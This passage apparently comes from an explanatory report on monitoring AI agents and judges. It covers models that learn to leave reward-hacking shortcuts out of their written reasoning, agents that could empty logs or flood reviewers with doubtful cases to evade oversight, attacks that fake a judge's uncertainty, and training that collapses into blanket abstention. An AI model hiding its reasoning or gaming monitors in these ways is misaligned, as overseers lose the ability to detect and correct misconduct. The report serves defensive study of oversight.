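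The larger model's results depended on its instructions as well as its evidence. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the four hidden kinds of fault fell from 100 points to 69. When it was told to check each step but saw only the reply, and had no "cannot tell" option, it passed 119 of 141 clean runs.

These numbers come from one simulated support desk and small, older models. Real faults also differ from planted ones. When a model drove the agent for 60 episodes, the agent had stopped early in all 13 episodes that the rule checker flagged, though the checker couldn't recognize two of the six kinds of fault. The zero in the table's top row applies more generally, because any judge that receives identical text for two runs can rate them differently only by chance.

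### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

A monitor may have a model's entire written reasoning and still lack the fact it needs, because the model never wrote it down. Google published an example in October 2026 alongside its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In the example, a small training run that was not part of any production model accidentally penalized the model being trained when its written reasoning revealed that it was taking a shortcut to a high score.

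*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run in which a penalty had access to the model's reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though only two runs were compared.

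After the change, reasoning that mentions no shortcut gives a monitor weaker evidence that none was used. Suppose 10% of solutions used a shortcut at the start, which the 26% rise would bring to 12.6% by the end. The monitor would have seen fewer mentions of shortcuts, and among solutions whose reasoning mentioned none, the share that used one would have risen from about 1.2% to 5.0%.

Reasoning can be uninformative even when nobody penalizes it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with rewards that contradicted the stated task. One task asked for an answer within a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while still reasoning about how to stay within it. Across three tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the runs in which a model exploited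 the reward.

The monitor in that study saw the task and the reasoning but not the output. In the word-limit task, counting the words in the output would have settled the question. Yan and Hewitt instead improved the reasoning. They had a language model infer what the reward favoured and added its description to the training prompts. The models then often mentioned the real goal, and detection scores rose by 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure.

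### An uninformative trace or a weak monitor

When a monitor misses something, the evidence may have been absent, or the monitor may have failed to use it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often confuse these two causes. If the monitor failed to use the evidence, longer or more honest reasoning from the monitored model won't help much.

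A jury of three OpenAI models graded other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury received the code, the model's reasoning and final answer, and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. On analyses by DeepSeek-14B, it matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. Across analyses by three models, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

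In one case, the analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of it. The jury accepted this claim unanimously, although nothing was missing from the record. In fact, the copies fit, because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

Two people who graded the DeepSeek-14B analyses agreed moderately well (kappa 0.56), while the jury's agreement with each of them was about 0.15. The second person had the same inputs as the jury, so those inputs probably contained enough for a better judgement. When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote code for each condition of a flaw, it marked almost no analysis as correct. As with the sufficiency check, requiring more evidence made the judge more cautious but no better at telling good cases from bad. The jury's models predate GPT-6, and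 newer ones may do better.

A monitor's success can be misleading in the same way. Li and colleagues gave another monitor 22 cases in which a model had either adopted or resisted a wrong answer attributed to an expert. The monitor classified every case correctly, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer. The test therefore provides no evidence that the reasoning helped.

Mohammadi's test with invented promises gives another example of a weak monitor. The judge that saw every step could have checked each promise against the log, but it caught one wording in all 8 runs and the other three in only 1 of 42. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found an extreme form of this weakness, in which judges sometimes accept nearly empty answers as correct.

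A developer can often tell whether a wrong verdict came from a thin record or a weak monitor by supplying the missing evidence. If the monitor then gets the verdict right, but still gets it wrong when it retries without the new evidence, the record was probably too thin. If the verdict is still wrong with the added evidence, a person or a stronger model can judge the same material. If they get it right, the monitor needs improving. If they also get it wrong, the material may still lack something, or the case may be hard for everyone.

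### Listing the evidence in advance

The first practical test follows from Janssen's criterion. The developer lists the evidence a case should contain before the monitor gives a verdict, and software or a separate model call checks which items are present.

The list should consist of facts rather than a fixed sequence of steps, which can be too rigid. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required each run to follow the support desk's procedure in exact order. On the scripted runs, it caught all 50 cases of a wrong tool call with no false alarms. But when a model drove the agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 episodes that the ordinary checker had passed, often because the agent had escalated a case twice. A looser version that allowed extra steps flagged only the 17 episodes where the agent had escalated without checking eligibility, which may be real gaps.

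The developer also needs to know whether the log is complete. If it isn't, the agent may have run an eligibility check that the log doesn't show. Numbering events as they occur would help, because a gap in the numbers would mean that an event is missing from the log.

### Comparing full and thinned copies

The second test is to take harmless runs and runs with misconduct, all with known answers, remove the decisive evidence from a copy of each, and compare the monitor's verdicts on the originals and the copies. If the thinned copies of a harmless run and a harmful one are identical, the monitor should answer "cannot tell" for both when asked what happened.

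The test needs a control. In Sheshanarayana and Goli's experiment, software chose which steps to hide without considering whether they mattered, so it's unclear how many abstentions were justified. A developer could make another copy of each run with an equally long but irrelevant passage removed. Suppose two monitors give these hypothetical results on 100 runs:

| Monitor | "Cannot tell" with decisive evidence removed | "Cannot tell" with irrelevant text removed |
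|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 65 |
| B | 60 | 5 |

Monitor A abstains more often when the evidence is missing, but it mostly reacts to any gap, whether or not the gap matters. Monitor B is much better at telling which gaps matter. The difference between the columns, 5 for A and 55 for B, measures this ability better than either column alone.

Running each copy more than once would show how many changes are due to instability. The gaps should also resemble the ones the platform produces, which could be done by running its real summarizer on full logs. The sample needs to be large, too. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only about 55% of its flags might be right.

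### Reporting sufficiency apart from the verdict

The third measure is to have the monitor report separately what it would decide and whether the evidence supports that decision. Under Sheshanarayana and Goli's sufficiency check, a judge that finds the evidence insufficient must abstain, so it can't report which way it leans. With separate fields, the monitor would report "pass, 0.5% risk, evidence insufficient" for the empty record at the start of this section and "pass, 0.05% risk, evidence sufficient" for the full one. The system could then let both runs proceed without treating them as equally well checked.

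Li and colleagues propose something similar for research claims about monitoring written reasoning. Each claim would come with a list of the links it depends on, each labeled supported, unsupported or assumed. A monitor could label the facts behind a verdict in the same way. For job abc123, "the agent called the delete command" would be supported and "the agent owned the job" would be assumed.

Since judges can be wrong about sufficiency, the developer should fill in this field from the evidence list where possible and test it on thinned copies. Even an imperfect field would help the developer choose which runs to look at again when there isn't time to recheck them all. Suppose a monitor passes 10,000 runs, 3,000 with empty records and 7,000 with full, clean ones. With the risks from the opening example, we would expect about 15 missed cases of misconduct among the runs with empty records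 and 3.5 among the rest. Recovering 1,000 of the missing records would give the monitor a chance to catch about 5 of these cases, while rechecking 1,000 of the full records would give it a chance to catch only about 0.5.

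## How a watched party can exploit abstention

Most of the thin records described so far come from lost logs and careless summaries. But someone who benefits from a verdict may thin the record on purpose, or make the judge unsure in some other way. That could be an agent that has broken a rule, a developer whose product is under evaluation, or an outsider who can influence what the monitor reads. What they can gain from a "cannot tell" verdict depends on how the system responds to it.

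If the system passes cases on which the judge or monitor abstains, a party that hides bad evidence gets through just as easily as one that has good evidence. If it blocks them, an outsider can stop a harmless run by making it look doubtful, without proving anything against it. If it escalates them, an attacker can send reviewers more doubtful cases than they can read, so the one that matters may never be reviewed.

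Suppose a platform handles 10,000 runs a day and its monitor abstains on 2% of them. Those 200 runs go to reviewers, who can read only 200 a day. If an attacker raises the abstention rate to 10%, the reviewers receive 1,000 runs a day and 800 go unreviewed.

Now suppose 10 of the original 200 runs involve misconduct and the 800 extra ones are all harmless. Reviewers who choose at random will read only about 2 of the 10. With the earlier losses of 100 for a missed case and 10 for a false alarm, the platform has three poor options for the rest:

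- Passing them lets through about 8 cases of misconduct, for a loss of 800.
- Blocking them stops about 792 harmless runs, for a loss of 7,920 (or less, if many are the attacker's own runs and nobody needs them).
- Keeping them in a queue adds four days of review work every day.

Limiting each account's share of review time would help. If no account could use more than 20 reviews a day, an account that sent 800 doubtful runs would leave 180 reviews for everyone else, enough for 90% of the original cases. The limit works less well if the attacker can open many accounts or make other people's runs look doubtful.

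### When a missing record becomes evidence

An empty record, which reveals nothing about misconduct if the platform loses records at random, becomes informative when bad runs are more likely than good ones to leave one. Suppose 0.5% of runs are bad, and 20% of bad runs but only 1% of good ones leave an empty record. Out of 10,000 runs, 10 bad ones and about 100 good ones then have empty records, and the probability of misconduct given an empty record is

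0.005 × 0.2 / (0.005 × 0.2 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 9.1%.

Passing or flagging such a run has an expected loss of about 9.1, compared with 1 for a review, so the monitor should escalate it. Only about 110 of these runs occur each day, so the reviewers could read them all.

*Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) states the general condition for data from sensors that can fail. Let *Y* be the correct label, *X* the data that did arrive, and *D* a list of which sensors reported. The pattern of gaps is informative if

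P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) ≠ P(*Y* | *X*)

for at least some cases. A monitor can use this information only if it has *D*, which for an agent run means knowing which parts of the record should be there and aren't. A list of expected evidence, drawn up in advance, would supply it.

An attacker can make empty records weaker evidence of misconduct by causing harmless runs to leave them too. If about 10% of good runs did so, the 10 bad runs would be among 1,000 empty records. The probability that a run with an empty record was bad would fall to 1%, where passing the run has the same expected loss as reviewing it. The added records would also exceed the reviewers' capacity.

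Better logging makes an empty record stronger evidence of misconduct. If the platform cut the share of good runs with empty records from 1% to 0.1%, an empty record would mean a 50% chance of misconduct. These rates also change as agents adapt. Once reviewers read every empty record, an agent hiding misconduct does better to leave an incomplete record instead.

### The economics of disclosure

Economists have studied when silence should count against the person who stays silent. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) summarizes the classic result that an informed party ends up revealing everything if it can prove any true claim. Grossman and Milgrom each published this result in 1981.

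To see why, suppose the quality of agents' work ranges from 1 to 5, each level is equally common, and every agent can prove its level. If a reader assumes silent agents are at the average level of 3, agents at levels 4 and 5 do better by showing their records. The average among the silent agents then falls to 2, so agents at level 3 show theirs, and the average falls to 1.5. Agents at level 2 then do the same, which leaves only level 1 silent, so a sceptical reader is right to assume that a silent agent is at level 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

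A party with bad evidence can stay silent if honest parties may also lack evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it wouldn't change the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager may have no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none.

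Suppose 50 of 100 agents lose their logs through no fault of their own, and the other 50 are spread evenly over the five levels. Agents at levels 1 and 2 now stay silent. The silent group has 70 members, with an average quality of

(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 ≈ 2.6.

Agents at levels 1 and 2 gain by staying silent, because a reader then assumes the silent group's average quality of 2.6, while agents at level 3 do better by showing their records. If only 10 of the 100 agents lose their logs, agents at level 2 also show their records, and the silent group's average falls to 1.7. Genuine losses therefore make it easier for other agents to withhold their records, and the fewer genuine losses there are, the more a reader can count a missing record against an agent.

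Real readers may not be sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many recipients trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. AI judges make much the same mistake when they pass bad runs whose incriminating steps have been removed.

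Jiang's own model is about records with a missing beginning. A new hedge fund often trades with its own money for a while before it seeks investors, then shows them part of its trading record. The investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can cut off early losses, and even a long record may have been cut. Some managers in the model still show early losses they could have hidden, because a very short record would make investors even more suspicious.

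The sub-agent that returned only its last turn left a record of this kind. If the platform logs the start time and the number of turns itself, a reader can see that the beginning is missing.

### Classifiers that never reward hiding

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) develops ways to train a classifier when some people hide data and others don't have it. Its main example is college admissions in the United States, where applicants can submit scores from the SAT, the ACT or both. A college can't tell whether an applicant with one score took one test or hid a bad result on the other.

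In the model, a person has a record *x* made up of features, some of which may be missing. People can leave out any feature but can't change or invent one. They know how the classifier works and leave out features when doing so gets them accepted. The classifier makes an error when its decision on the remaining features is wrong.

A classifier *f*, which returns 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", is *truthful* if

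*f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*x*′)

whenever *x*′ is *x* with some features removed. In other words, showing more never hurts. Suppose the college would like to accept applicants with a high ACT score and no SAT score, but reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It can't do both, because applicants in the second group would hide their SAT scores. In the paper's example, the classifier with the fewest errors rejects both groups, including honest applicants who took only the ACT.

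We can consider only truthful classifiers without losing anything, because any other classifier can be replaced by a truthful one that gives each person the outcome they would have obtained by withholding. Krishnaswamy and colleagues also prove that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a set of tests, and a person needs to pass only one. Each test requires certain features and rejects anyone missing any of them.

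They offer three ways to train such a classifier:

- *MINCUT* divides all possible records into "accept" and "reject" with as few errors as possible, and rules out any division in which removing features turns a rejection into an acceptance. It is optimal if the developer knows how common every record is, but it overfits when there are many features.
- *HILL-CLIMBING* trains several classifiers on different sets of features and accepts anyone whom at least one of them accepts. It retrains each classifier on the people whom all the others reject, and repeats this until the error rate stops falling.
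- *IC-LR* is a form of logistic regression in which feature values and their weights can't be negative. A missing feature counts as zero, so leaving one out can never raise a person's score.

The researchers tested these methods on four credit datasets, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. They removed 20% of the values at random to represent information that wasn't deliberately withheld. The table shows accuracy with four features. The ordinary classifier is a logistic regression that fills each gap with a typical value.

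| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HILL-CLIMBING | 79.2% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| MINCUT | 77.0% | 58.0% | 50.1% | 65.2% |
| IC-LR | 78.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Ordinary, applicants withhold | 79.1% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Ordinary, applicants report everything | 79.6% | 66.3% | 71.4% | 67.0% |

The ordinary classifier performed well on the Australian and Polish data because the typical values happened to count against applicants, so they had little reason to hide anything. But when applicants had more features to hide, using all 64 features of the Polish data, grouped into bins, its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 50.3% when they withheld data. IC-LR scored 77.3% whether or not applicants could withhold data, so in this case protection against hiding lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

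A truthful monitor would never treat a run better because part of its log was missing. If an agent can empty any log, including one that shows clear misconduct, the monitor must give an empty log the worst outcome, which amounts to failing it by default. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this approach disadvantages people who honestly lack data, such as immigrants without a credit history. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if one person could be accepted with no data, everyone could.

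However, the rule only has to cover gaps that the agent can create. If the platform prevents the agent from tampering with the log of tool calls, the monitor can treat a gap in that log more leniently.

### How much checking is enough

A developer can also discourage hiding by checking some of the doubtful cases. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model people who can either improve honestly or fake a feature such as their reported assets. Faking has an effective price of

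*c* + *p*Δ,

where *c* is the cost of faking, *p* is the probability of detection, and Δ is how much worse it is to be caught than accepted. People fake only if this price is lower than the cost of the honest route, and only if acceptance is worth it.

In the paper's example, earning a credential costs 0.6, faking the asset report costs 0.2, and Δ is 2. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The two routes cost the same at 20%, because 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. Checking more often than that deters nobody else and exposes more honest people to false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the best level of checking in their model is the lowest one that deters gaming.

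In the flood example, reviewers read a random 200 of 1,000 doubtful runs, or 20%. Partial review can still deter hiding if the penalty is large enough and the reviewers recognize misconduct. The selection must be random, because an agent that can predict which runs will go unreviewed risks no penalty in those runs.

Rare checks with heavy penalties can deter as well as frequent checks with light ones, since only the product *p*Δ matters. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm prefers the rare checks if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm prefers the frequent ones. The model assumes that people know the detection rate and take it into account. That is plausible for a developer or a user, but an AI agent may not respond to a penalty this way unless it was trained to.

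A developer can't assume that hiding a monitor's conditions for abstention will make the monitor harder to exploit. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones instead. They find that this secrecy can make the decision-maker's results worse.

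### Robustness and ordinary performance

An attacker who can make small changes to an input may also push a classifier into a wrong verdict. Abstaining on doubtful inputs helps to prevent this, but it has a cost. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, define two error rates:

- The *nominal error* is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on.
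- The *adversarial error* is the share of altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong without abstaining.

If the boundary between the two verdicts stays fixed, abstaining on a wider range of inputs provably raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, whichever inputs the developer adds.

Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 ordinary cases wrong and 300 of 1,000 altered ones. The developer then makes it abstain on a range that contains 80 of the ordinary cases it got right and 120 of the altered cases it got wrong. The nominal error rises from 5% to 13%, and the adversarial error falls from 30% to 18%. The proof is essentially this count for a range of any shape. Al Makdah and colleagues found the same trade-off in four classifiers of handwritten digits.

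Nominal error rises only because the classifier abstains more often, and it gives no more wrong answers than before. A better classifier can reduce both errors. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) started with a classifier that abstained on any input close to its decision boundary. They then trained a single network to classify and abstain together, and on two image datasets it had lower errors of both kinds than the first classifier.

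Adversarial error counts every abstention on an altered input as a success for the defence, even if the attacker wanted the classifier to abstain, so a classifier that always abstains has an adversarial error of zero. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on these *availability attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to make a classifier hand too many cases to people. A developer who tests a monitor should therefore also report how often it abstains on altered inputs and compare that with its rate on unaltered ones.

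### Attacks on the choice of expert

Some systems have a *router*, a model that decides whether to handle a case automatically or send it to one of several experts. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) shows that small changes to an input can mislead the router even if they don't affect the experts. An *untargeted* attack sends the case to any unsuitable expert, while a *targeted* attack sends it to a particular one, perhaps because that expert is weak, or is paid per case and has a deal with the attacker.

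Their defence, SARD, trains the router to give stable answers. For each training case, it estimates the most that a change to the case, within a fixed size limit, could shift the router's scores for the experts. It penalizes the router for that shift and for choosing an expert who performs badly on the case.

The guarantee, called *consistency*, is that under certain assumptions about the router, as the training loss approaches its minimum, the loss from bad routing under the worst permitted changes approaches its own minimum. The training objective is therefore the right one to minimize. Consistency doesn't guarantee that a particular trained router will resist attack, and it doesn't cover changes above the size limit.

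| Task and measure | Router | No attack | Untargeted attack | Worst targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels, accuracy | Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Image labels, accuracy | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| House prices, error (lower is better) | Standard | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| House prices, error (lower is better) | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Object detection, precision score | Standard | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
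| Object detection, precision score | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

SARD prevented most of the damage, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.8 percentage points on the image labels and very slightly on the other tasks. The experts were simulations or other models, so the experiments didn't test what happens when people have too much to read. The attacks were also small numerical changes to images and tables, which are quite different from changes to an agent's log. Even a robust router can't keep reviewers from being overloaded, because if 800 extra runs really are doubtful, it will correctly send them all for review.

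### When the owner feigns uncertainty

The owner of a judge can abuse abstention too. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention. Instead, the lender's model outputs low confidence for them, and the lender sends them through a review so burdensome that many give up.

The researchers built such an attack, called Mirage, to show that it is practical. The owner trains the model normally on everyone outside the target group. For people in the group, the training pulls the model's probabilities towards an even split, with a small bias *ε* towards the right answer. If there are *C* possible answers, the right one gets a probability of

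*ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*C*.

With two answers and *ε* = 0.2, the model's confidence in its preferred answer is 60%. A lender that abstains below 70% would then abstain on nearly the whole group, even though the preferred answer is still usually right. In a test on credit data, the target group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the attack.

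A calibration audit can detect the attack, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. Confidential Guardian sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If the model is right on 94 of 100 answers given with 60% confidence, the gap is 34 points.

The owner might refuse to hand over a valuable model, or might give the auditor false confidence scores. Confidential Guardian deals with both problems by using *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The audit has three steps:

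1. The owner makes a cryptographic commitment to one model, which prevents a later swap.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers, and the owner proves that the confidence scores for them came from the committed model.
3. The owner proves that the gap in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Without the third step, proving that the scores came from the model would not be enough, because Mirage builds the false uncertainty into the model itself.

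The table shows results on five datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 5.3% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 3.3, 9.1 | 0.03 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 images | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 | Up to 333 seconds |
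| UTKFace (ages from photos) | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 | 333 seconds |
| Credit | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 | 0.42 seconds |
| Adult (income) | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 | 0.73 seconds |

Mirage barely changed accuracy but at least doubled the calibration error on every dataset. On the credit data, the average error was still only 2.9 points because the target group was so small, but the gap in the bin containing that group was 11.4 points. This is why it helps to test each bin separately.

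The proofs are practical for small models. At these speeds, a laptop would take about 7 minutes to run an audit with 1,000 reference cases on the credit model, but nearly four days on the face model. A language model used as a judge would be far larger than either.

The audit also depends on the reference cases. When Rabanser and colleagues removed members of the target group from the reference set, the attack became much harder to detect. An owner can choose a larger *ε* to make the false uncertainty less obvious, but this makes the target group harder to separate from everyone else. Because a model can be badly calibrated for innocent reasons, the researchers recommend treating a failed audit as grounds for investigation, not as proof of abuse.

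A dishonest owner could also withhold evidence from the judge, which this audit would miss. If a lender stops collecting income documents from one group, its model may have good reason to be unsure about that group. The model's confidence would match its accuracy, and it could pass a calibration audit on reference cases with complete documents. To catch this, an auditor would need to compare both the records the judge receives for different groups and the confidence it reports.

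## What happens when "cannot tell" earns a reward

A developer can try to teach a judge to abstain by rewarding "cannot tell" during training. The main experiments with this reward train models to answer questions, mostly trivia and school mathematics. The arithmetic of the reward should also apply to judges, since verdicts are right or wrong just as answers are, and developers can train both kinds of model with the same methods. The experimental results may carry over less well. A model that answers trivia abstains because it never learned a fact, but a judge should also abstain when the fact is missing from the record. A judge also often chooses between only two verdicts, so a blind guess is right about half the time, unlike in trivia, where it is almost always wrong.

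### Why a right-or-wrong reward makes guessing pay

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and abstaining scores 0, so the model scores highest by always guessing.

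A *three-way reward* gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Chow's threshold follows from these rewards: answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

Many of the experiments use *GRPO*, a training method that samples a group of responses to the same question and compares them. Each response gets an *advantage*,

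(reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention. With the right-or-wrong reward, both earn 0, both advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing. With a three-way reward and λ = 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and the abstention has +1. If the group instead consists of one right answer and one abstention, the right answer has +1 and the abstention has −1. The same reward can therefore encourage abstention on questions the model never gets right and discourage it on questions the model can answer.

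### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models this way, with λ = 1, on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table shows CRAG results for Llama-3.1-8B when it could read retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

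The model trained with the three-way reward gave about 4 fewer right answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the other model got nearly all of them wrong.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one earns −1 and abstaining earns *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2.

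| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, because it gives the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score also counts an abstention as 0. If each abstention were worth half a right answer to the user, the model trained with +0.5 would come first, with 51.6 points to 49.2. The experiment shows more clearly that the abstention rate rises with the reward.

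For a judge with two verdicts, λ = 1 would give almost no reason to abstain, because the probability it assigns to its preferred verdict never falls below the 50% threshold. Teaching such a judge to abstain requires a larger penalty, but training has gone wrong with larger penalties.

### Reinforced Hesitation

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tried telling models about the penalty instead of training them on it. They warned 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, so most would have scored better by never answering.

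The researchers then trained copies of the small model Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Their method, *Reinforced Hesitation*, uses the three-way reward with a different λ for each copy. The copy trained with λ = 0 got about 15% of puzzles wrong. The copy trained with λ = 1 got fewer than 2% wrong, and it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

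With a higher penalty of λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only 10% of them by step 300. With λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

On competition mathematics, a larger model responded more smoothly to the penalty. Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of problems. With λ = 1, it got 87.6% of problems right, only one percentage point less than with no penalty, and 6.25% wrong.

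A developer might prefer a single model that adjusts to any penalty given in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on a random mix of penalties. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points for separately trained models.

### The pull towards silence

Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and loses 4 points for each error. If it always answers, it averages

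0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5,

and if it always abstains, it averages 0. Silence is therefore better than answering everything.

Answering selectively could be better still. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. It earns 0.75 per answer on the easier half and loses 1.75 per answer on the harder half. If it answers only the easier half, it averages 0.375 over all the questions. But for the model to learn this, training must lower the answer rate on hard questions without lowering it on easy ones. If the model can't yet distinguish them, training will, on average, push it to answer both kinds less often.

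This arithmetic fits the puzzle results quite well. The model trained with no penalty (λ = 0) got about 84% of puzzles right and 16% wrong, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of about 5.2. The models trained with penalties of 5 or less learned to abstain selectively, the one with 10 nearly stopped answering before it recovered, and the one with 20 never recovered. Collapse isn't inevitable above the break-even point, though. In mathematics that point was about 7.8, and the model trained with a penalty of 10 still answered most problems.

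Judges could easily be in the same position. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72% of pairs in Jung and colleagues' test. A judge that accurate would lose reward on average by always giving a verdict if the penalty for a wrong one were above about 2.6.

### How training gets stuck

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that a model can slide into silence and stay there for a very long time, even on questions it could answer well. In their analysis, the model first decides whether to answer. Let *a* be the probability that it answers a question and *m* the average reward for answering it, which Chow's rule compares with zero. The average reward for the question is *a* × *m*. Training doesn't change *a* directly. It changes the log-odds of answering, *v*, and the push on *v* (the *gradient* of the reward) is

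*a*(1 − *a*) × *m*.

The factor *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Training therefore gives a model that has almost stopped answering almost no push to resume, even on a question with a high *m*. The model rarely samples an answer that could earn a reward. If it has a 0.1% chance of answering and responses are sampled in groups of eight, 99.2% of groups contain only abstentions.

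Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which charges the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. One might expect it to pull the model back towards answering. If β is the strength of the penalty and *v*₀ is the starting value of *v*, the size of this pull is

β × *a*(1 − *a*) × |*v* − *v*₀|.

The pull contains the same vanishing factor. Suppose β = 0.01 and a model starts by answering 90% of the time. When its answer rate has fallen to 50%, the pull is about 0.0055. At 0.1%, the pull is about 0.00009, which is about 60 times weaker, even though the model has moved much further from where it started.

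The total KL penalty for never answering is also small. For this model, it would be 0.01 × ln(1/0.1) ≈ 0.023, while abstaining every time would avoid a loss of 0.45 if each answer lost 0.5 on average. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would help, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero, but standard training doesn't use that version.

The proof needs three conditions:

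- Answering everything loses reward on average.
- The model decides whether to answer different questions through the same few parameters, and its confidence signal has a limited range. Lowering the answer rate on hard questions then lowers it on easy ones too.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Removing any one of these prevents the collapse in the models the proof covers. For example, if every question had its own setting, the model would learn to follow Chow's rule almost exactly.

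During the collapse, the average reward rises towards zero. In the opening example it would rise from −0.5 to 0, so a developer who watched only the average reward would think training was going well.

### Testing the collapse

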